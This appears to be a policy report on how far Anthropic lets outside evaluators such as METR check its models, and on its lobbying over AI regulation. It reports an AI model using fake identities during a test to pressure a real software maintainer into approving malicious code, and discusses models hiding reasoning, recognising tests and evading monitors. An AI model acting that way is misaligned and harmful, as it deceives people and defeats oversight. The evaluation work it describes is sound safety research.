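Mowshowitz also rejected the comparison with workplace safety. Workplace accidents are ordinary dangers that officials can weigh against benefits, whereas a mistake about a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even workplace law lets a court halt a dangerous practice before hearing from the employer.

Critics also thought the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion was too high. AI developers had disclosed several incidents that summer in which AI agents hacked or probed websites, and none of those reported by October appeared to have come near that level of harm. Cimino answered that Anthropic had copied the figures from California law and that causing less harm than that would not protect a company from liability. He agreed it was probably time to reconsider the figures.

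SB 53 uses these figures to help define the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to determine whether a court can stop a model. A threshold that works for disclosure may be too high for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures for its emergency orders, so this objection is not a reason to prefer it to the draft.

Hashim saw the draft as self-protection by a company that a capricious government had targeted, and thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. The June episode makes the self-protection plausible. It is harder to show that business interests came first, because a company that sincerely feared political abuse might also have asked for a court and a high standard of proof. The lack of evaluator standards is better evidence for Hashim's view, since it makes outside checks easier for developers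 and does little to restrain a hostile official.

Cimino promised new wording only on preemption and offered further discussion of blocking and thresholds. No revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, when Amodei said he had not read the draft. Amodei's November outline asked that the government be able to block models through an administrative process, while the draft would leave that decision to a court. Until Anthropic replaces the draft, the congressional offices that received it have two conflicting requests from the company.

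## How far has Anthropic let outsiders check its own models?

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its models since 2023, on terms it sets. At first they had little access and could publish little of what they found. In October 2026 the company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, roughly the access its own risk-assessment staff have. It also gave up its right to veto what they publish. Anthropic still decides what they must redact, and they cannot force it to delay a release.

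### The first tests

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. The team was testing Claude in June 2023, when Anthropic asked for mandatory red teaming. It became a separate nonprofit that December, according to METR's *Updates* list. METR later said that its early work with AI companies was done under non-disclosure agreements and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It said this to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the leading labs and would warn everyone if it saw something worrying.

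Anthropic had told the US government in 2023 that ordinary API access was not enough. But it also said that working with the testers took a lot of scientific and engineering support from its own staff. That is plausible for deep access, but it should take much less work to let testers use a forthcoming model through an API, with and without its safeguards. A better reason for caution was that early access can leak a company's product plans.

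Government testers had a clearer role. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. They published their technical report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and no American law would have required it to hold the model back after a bad result.

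### What the Responsible Scaling Policy promised

Since 2023, Anthropic has promised more outside review but weakened its promise about what it would do after a bad result. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it promised to pause if a model's dangerous abilities outran its safeguards, but its own staff would decide whether that had happened.

By late 2024 Anthropic had also committed to asking outside experts for feedback on its reports about models' capabilities and safeguards, and to funding new evaluators. Feedback is a weak check because a company can choose sympathetic experts or ignore criticism.

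Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, added external review, so an outsider could now tell the public that Anthropic had misjudged a risk. But Anthropic no longer promised to pause unilaterally if the outsider was right. The old policy promised a pause but left Anthropic to judge whether one was necessary.

### The 2025 pilot review

Anthropic tried external review before making it part of the policy. In the summer of 2025 it wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, was very low but not negligible.

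According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team began its official review on 20 August and published it ten weeks later. Anthropic gave the team an unredacted draft, an internal critique of that draft, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its performance on dangerous abilities.

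The list exposed a mistake. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Training that puts pressure on that text may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible for Opus 4. When METR asked for supporting details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted the correction by asking a specific question and following up on the answer, without running a test.

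METR had limited means of checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's official replies, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into newer models. Its review therefore depended partly on Anthropic's honesty.

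METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but thought that recognising a test might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was weaker evidence than the company believed.

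Anthropic addressed many of the criticisms before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The redactions were small and covered topics such as training methods, data filtering and differences between models. METR considered them reasonable, but asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic added some information about this to the public report.

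### A survey of sixteen employees

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

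METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 could not do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

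METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several faults in the survey. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the survey would have shown them all choosing that answer. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, which may have encouraged them to play down the model's abilities.

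Five people initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them individually, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey.

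A larger problem was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If a model ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Its own testing persuaded it, along with the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

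METR began this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. It wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including one about the missing survey answer. Neither version applied to Mythos Preview, a more capable model that some customers already had by May.

### More access during 2026

In March a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Seven months later METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, so Anthropic was not the only company to allow this kind of access.

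In May METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models. The companies also shared non-public information, including how they used the models in-house, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). According to METR's explanation of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could read the models' chains of thought and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

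Testing models that only a company's staff use gives evaluators information that a check before public release can miss. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before deployment, so testing them just before release is an inadequate way to manage the risk. It continued to do such tests, though, and on 22 September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, three months after a similar summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

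A different reviewer, the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, published a trial review in July of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons. It also agreed that the risk from new kinds of weapon was low, with considerable uncertainty.

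These reviews were much more thorough than anything SB 53 requires. But the reviewers mostly examined Anthropic's reasoning about models it had already released, so their criticisms came too late to affect those releases.

### Employee-like access for METR

On 15 October 2026, about a month after Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators, Anthropic announced that it had begun to do so. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

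Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, so they can watch training and safeguards from inside without waiting for a finished model or a written report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

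Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. It reasons that evaluators also work with competitors, and that design details could do a lot of damage if leaked but seldom matter to a risk assessment. When those details do matter, staff can get approval to share them. The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

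The six people from METR have to keep their work separate from their METR colleagues, including those on other projects with Anthropic. They can publish their views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its approval. Anthropic can require them to remove information in predefined categories, such as text that reproduces confidential intellectual property. As 春夏冬 noted, Anthropic has the final say on what falls into these categories. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

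Suppose the developer of the fictional model Heron accepted embedded evaluators on these terms, and they concluded from internal test results that Heron's filter was too weak. The developer could not suppress the conclusion, but it could remove the test results by classifying them as confidential, and the evaluators could only reply that they disagreed. Readers would see the conclusion without being able to check it.

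Anthropic divides evaluators into three levels, and only METR's team has reached the top one. Evaluators at the lowest level see what Anthropic chooses to show them and need its approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. Anthropic wants several organisations at the top level eventually but has set no date.

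### METR's reviews of the August risk report

METR's next two publications about Anthropic came from work that had begun before the new terms. On 20 October it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

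Part of Anthropic's argument was that models were unlikely to have serious, undiscovered faults that appeared only in certain situations. According to 春夏冬, METR pointed to incidents that had already shown such faults, which cast doubt on the whole case for thinking them unlikely.

METR had also seen the private version of the report, which included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. From these examples, METR concluded that the public evidence made the monitoring look stronger than it was, and understated how likely a model was to sabotage safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. METR asked Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items and to have someone test the whole monitoring system by attacking it.

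The section on automated research had a similar problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

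METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

### The redacted assessment

On the same day, METR published a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

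The data included scores for models Anthropic had not released and the date each model became available to most employees. METR could use those dates to see how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Brinsa reported that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

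Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in it that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

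There is a serious reason for the redactions, since a company that wants the industry to slow down should not publish information that would help it speed up. But the same information is commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic was protecting the public rather than its own lead.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reported that this happened midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. The check would have helped show whether the company's use of computing power matched its public emphasis on safety.

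The terms of publication varied from one project to the next.

| Published | Subject | Could Anthropic block publication? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR on the pilot sabotage report | It reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement | Confidential information, but it removed nothing |
| May 2026 | METR on automated research, February report | Yes | Sensitive information, but it removed nothing |
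| May 2026 | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | No editorial control | Non-public evidence that it did not approve |
| July 2026 | SecureBio on chemical and biological risks | Yes | It had redaction rights |
| 20 October 2026 | METR on misalignment, August report | Yes | Any part, but it removed nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | METR on the speed of research | METR controlled its conclusions | Any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence |
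| Future work | METR's embedded team | No | Information in predefined categories |

Anthropic allowed every review in the table to be published, including several that criticised its reasoning. METR reported that Anthropic did not make it change its conclusions in the 2025 pilot or the October 2026 review. That is a good record for a company with a veto. But an evaluator who knows about the veto may soften a review in advance, and outsiders would not see that.

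The new terms might not have prevented the November redactions, because Anthropic can still remove measures of research progress if it can classify them as confidential intellectual property. The terms can be judged by whether METR's embedded team can publish enough evidence for readers to follow its reasoning.

### Who pays, and who is independent?

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million. That reduces its financial dependence on the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

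METR also has personal ties to the industry. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could take back any authority it gave the group. The essay quoted METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

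Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without the company's approval. That change answers part of the criticism, because an evaluator that can publish its disagreement has some influence even without legal power. But the comparison with auditors is still awkward for Anthropic, which had asked in June for evaluators to be free of major conflicts of interest and to disclose their connections. METR has disclosed its connections, but social ties are hard to avoid in a field where most of the experts know one another.

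Money is a greater concern with the consulting firm Accenture, which agreed in September to evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic pays for this work directly. It says a common fund or government money would be better, but neither exists yet. The two companies also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one customer, but it is being asked to criticise a valuable business partner.

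### Too few auditors, or too little access?

Anthropic has long argued that capable evaluators are scarce. In an online discussion of the 2024 RSP, one of its employees said that no third party could carry out a strong audit of the company, and pointed out that METR itself said it did not fill that role. A critic replied that METR had complained about confidentiality and poor access, and that Anthropic could fix both.

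A METR staff member wrote that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger constraint than METR's capacity or expertise. The staff member said this was especially true of work that needs few people, such as reviewing a safety policy, going through a checklist, or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe.

Later events mostly support METR. In 2025 a small team with a checklist and an unredacted draft found an error that Anthropic had missed. In 2026 Anthropic adopted the idea of evaluators working inside the company, and METR had people ready about a month after Amodei's announcement. Anthropic could probably have tried something similar earlier.

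But some fields do have a shortage of evaluators. METR said it lacked the expertise to judge whether models were close to automating dangerous research in biology or cybersecurity. Evaluations can also take a lot of work: a study of a single question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. If Congress gave every large developer six months to find an evaluator, as Anthropic proposed in June, there might not be enough good evaluators.

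Access cannot make up for poor methods either. Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers had no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies did not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. In Cotra's view, nobody can develop good standards while the public has to rely on experts' opaque judgment. The November redactions illustrate this problem. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

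Testing can also go wrong. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reported that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Even an experienced government tester needs to keep a capable model away from people who have not agreed to take part.

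### How Anthropic scores on its own rules

Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets out what evaluators should receive and what they should be free to do. No law yet requires Anthropic to meet these terms, but its conduct shows how seriously it takes its own proposal.

| Demand in the framework | Anthropic's record by November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the most capable models | METR tested internal models for its May report and now has a team inside the company | Largely met |
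| An unredacted risk report | METR and SecureBio both saw private versions | Met |
| Reasonable answers to questions | Anthropic answered dozens, but cancelled the check on computing | Mostly met |
| No financial interest or major conflict | METR took no fee but has social ties, while Accenture is a paid partner | Partly met |
| Freedom to publish criticism | METR's embedded team has it, but other evaluators have fewer rights | Partly met |
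| Regular outside reviews of risk reports | Reviewers have covered parts of the February and August reports | Partly met |
| A public report that gives readers a similar view of the risk | METR agreed on the overall level, but private evidence made two dangers look worse | Partly met |

Anthropic's record is strongest on giving outside evaluators access and weakest on what it lets the public see. Its evaluators have learned a great deal, and some have criticised the company openly. But Anthropic kept secret most of the best evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own development, the most important question METR studied in 2026.

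In 2023, Anthropic asked for mandatory outside testing of advanced models before release, and its record looks weaker by that standard. The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, and METR did the same for Opus 5.5 in 2026, but most of the detailed reviews came later. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the report's assessment date. Meanwhile, Anthropic had prepared Opus 5.5 for release.

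Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, because they can see a problem while Anthropic is still training the model. They could then warn the company's staff and, if nobody listened, the public. But they are in a weaker position than the bank supervisors Amodei compared them to. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors, who report to an agency that can restrict its business.

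## Has its lobbying matched its stated support for outside checks?

At the state level in 2026, Anthropic's lobbying matched its public support for outside checks, and it took a different position from OpenAI and Google on the strictest proposal. The clearest mismatch was in Congress, where its draft bill would have overridden state laws of the kind it was supporting in Massachusetts. Its lobbying in 2025 is harder to judge because much of the bargaining was private.

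A fair test compares what Anthropic asked of lawmakers with what it was saying in public at the time, rather than judging its 2025 lobbying by a framework it published in June 2026. But a company could pass this test by asking for very little both in public and in private, so it also helps to look at what other developers wanted from the same bill.

### Federal preemption

When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*. The Verge item *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted a federal transparency standard, and warned that a moratorium without one would stop states from acting and leave no national policy. Anthropic publicly proposed a transparency law that July, which fits his position.

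Congress dropped the moratorium, but Anthropic was one of many opponents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that governors, attorneys general and state legislators had also objected, and that a later attempt to attach preemption to defence legislation failed. The White House then tried an executive order in December 2025, which, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the administration recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws.

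Members of Congress then began to combine preemption with safety rules. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who later worked together on the FRONTIER Act, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three months later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state laws and give AI companies a duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models.

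Anthropic said publicly that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for strong federal rules. Amodei wrote in December 2026 that the company had put substantial resources into fighting several preemption attempts, but he did not name them or say what it had asked for in each case. The op-ed confirms he opposed the first. Anthropic's own draft bill, which would have replaced several kinds of state law with fairly weak federal rules, suggests the company would have accepted less than it said in public.

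### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally required the use of outside evaluators, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 did not. CSIS attributes the change to fierce opposition but does not name the opponents. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays critics' charge that Anthropic systematically tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules in the EU, in SB 1047 and in the RAISE Act. Readers can check the claim about SB 1047 against Anthropic's letters, but checking the claim about RAISE would require similar evidence of what the company asked New York's legislators to change.

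Even if Anthropic wanted New York to drop the duty, that would have been consistent with its 2025 public proposals, which asked only for transparency. It would have been much harder to reconcile with Amodei's November 2024 statement that testing had to be mandatory.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026. The bill requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, testified that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

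Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards yet. Anthropic had often said the field was immature, so by supporting the bill it accepted a mandate before the field was ready.

But OpenAI did the same in Illinois, so this does not set Anthropic apart. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI saw the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

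### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require outside evaluations of the AI models themselves. The bill is the closest test of whether Anthropic's lobbying has matched its stated support for outside checks, because it would turn much of Anthropic's June framework into legal duties and Anthropic's largest rivals opposed it.

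The main duties are in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate amendment of 23 July. A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days and have an independent evaluator assess its models at least every 120 days. The evaluator would form its own view of each catastrophic risk, judge how far the models could automate AI research, and review the developer's risk report. It would have access to unredacted documents and the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would have to publish its own report, with limited redactions, within 30 days of giving it to the developer. The developer could make evaluators work on its premises and restrict their note-taking.

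The text is so similar to Anthropic's framework that it was probably based on it. Both say that a reader of the risk report should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the developer's. Both also have the evaluator check the report's completeness, rigour and redactions, and suggest rating evaluators partly on the quality of their published reasoning.

| Question | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Massachusetts amendment, July 2026 |
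|---|---|---|
| How often do outsiders assess the risks? | Regularly, with a new risk report at least every six months | At least every 120 days, plus a yearly compliance audit |
| Who pays the evaluator? | Evaluators can have no financial interest in the developer, and a common fund is optional | The developer may pay market rates if no other funding exists, but the fee cannot depend on the results |
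| How does the public learn about conflicts of interest? | Evaluators might disclose their funding and other ties | Evaluators must report their funding and recent work for the developer to the attorney general, and list conflicts in their reports |
| Who sets standards for evaluators? | Left to policymakers | The attorney general, who must also study licensing |
| When do evaluations start? | Within six months of enactment | 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later |
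| Must a release wait for the evaluator? | No | No |

Under the proposal, Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal is much weaker in this respect than Anthropic's framework, whose remedies go as far as restricting models in use. The maximum fine is $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (中财网, 2026).

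The shorter interval would give the public an outside review of the fictional model Heron at least two months sooner. Suppose the evaluator finishes one assessment on 31 January and Heron goes on sale on 1 April. The next assessment would be due by 31 May, and the public could read it by 30 June, compared with 1 September in the earlier example based on Anthropic's framework. Customers would still use Heron for up to three months before anyone outside the company published an opinion of its weak filter, and Massachusetts could not then order the developer to withdraw it.

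Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill, asking them to copy Illinois instead and warning that "fragmented oversight" would lead to an "unhappy result". Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

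OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. This objection is weak because the amendment, as worded, does not make any release wait for an evaluator. The evaluations could still take up staff time, and a developer might delay a launch if it expected a bad report. OpenAI's preference for a uniform rule is more consistent with its earlier support for Illinois. It later said independent assessments should be a federal matter.

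Google objected that no testing standards existed, so developers could not know what results to expect or whether they were complying, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The amendment partly supports this objection. The attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to develop the plan for standards, but evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, so the first evaluators might have to choose their own methods.

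Anthropic supported a bill that would add to its obligations. It had already let METR and others review parts of its risk reports, but the bill would require an evaluation of every catastrophic risk about three times a year, by evaluators with a legal right to publish. However, the bill gives the state no power to block models and may never pass, so supporting it was a smaller concession.

The bill was still at risk of failing in December. The House had passed its own version in July by 148 votes to 2, without any rules for frontier AI. Six legislators, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, had been negotiating since 30 July. The bill dies unless both chambers agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One lead negotiator said on 3 December that legislators might not finish all twelve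 bills under negotiation, although another was optimistic. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to accept them.

Anthropic's federal draft conflicts badly with this campaign. The company was supporting the Massachusetts evaluations while showing congressional offices a bill that would override state laws on third-party evaluation. If both had passed, developers would probably have been exempt from the Massachusetts rules and subject instead to a federal system in which evaluators could certify themselves. Anthropic agreed to narrow the preemption clause only after *Politico* published the draft.

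### Political money and registered lobbying

Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that advocates AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Amodei also wrote in December that Anthropic had funded efforts to counter Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation.

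This spending fits Anthropic's public support for regulation, but it is weak evidence of the company's position on outside testing, because a candidate who favours AI safeguards may want only transparency. Federal lobbying disclosures are also limited as evidence. Companies must report how much they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not which changes they ask for, so a large sum could have paid for efforts to strengthen a bill or to weaken it.

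Anthropic's logo also appeared on the stage at an Axios event where Massachusetts lawmaker Finegold argued for state safeguards (photograph in Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and of undermining startups with exaggerated warnings. The Decoder reported that the criticism focused on Anthropic's support for SB 53. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In August 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation (2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants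 a ‘DMV for AI’*).

Regulatory capture usually means that an agency serves the companies it is supposed to regulate, but the complaint about Anthropic is mostly that it wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. Amodei replied in August that the rules it supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). This is a good answer for startups, but it is less convincing for a developer just above the threshold, which would need the same evaluations as Anthropic with much less money to pay for them. In Massachusetts, however, the developers reported to be objecting were OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford an evaluator.

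The charge is harder to dismiss for open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic did not sign the appeal. Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

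The exception for dangerous capabilities could cover many open models. As these models improve, those good enough to take Anthropic's customers will often be the most likely to fail a safety test. A rule against releasing them might still be right, because a developer cannot recall published weights. But since the rule would also serve Anthropic's business interests, the case for it has to rest on evidence about the models.

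The older kind of capture, in which firms influence their regulator, deserves more attention. In August Amodei endorsed a central regulator similar to FINRA, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American brokers. Those firms fund it, and a federal agency oversees it. An AI regulator like this could hire experts quickly, but there are so few frontier developers that each would provide a large share of its budget. Government oversight would have to be strong enough to stop them from using that funding to influence the regulator.

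### The charge of racing while warning

Critics such as Mowshowitz also object that Anthropic warns that AI is moving too fast while competing for the lead, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Anthropic made this objection harder to answer in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's dangerous abilities.

A company can race to develop AI and still sincerely want rules that would slow everyone down. Anthropic could argue that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, while a law would bind them all. But this defence depends largely on what it asks lawmakers for. Hashim points out that Anthropic has long justified staying at the frontier partly by the influence it gains in Washington. Support for strong outside checks in Massachusetts is a good use of that influence, but a federal draft that critics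 considered weaker than a bill already before Congress is not. Hashim feared that the draft could use up a rare chance to pass something stronger.

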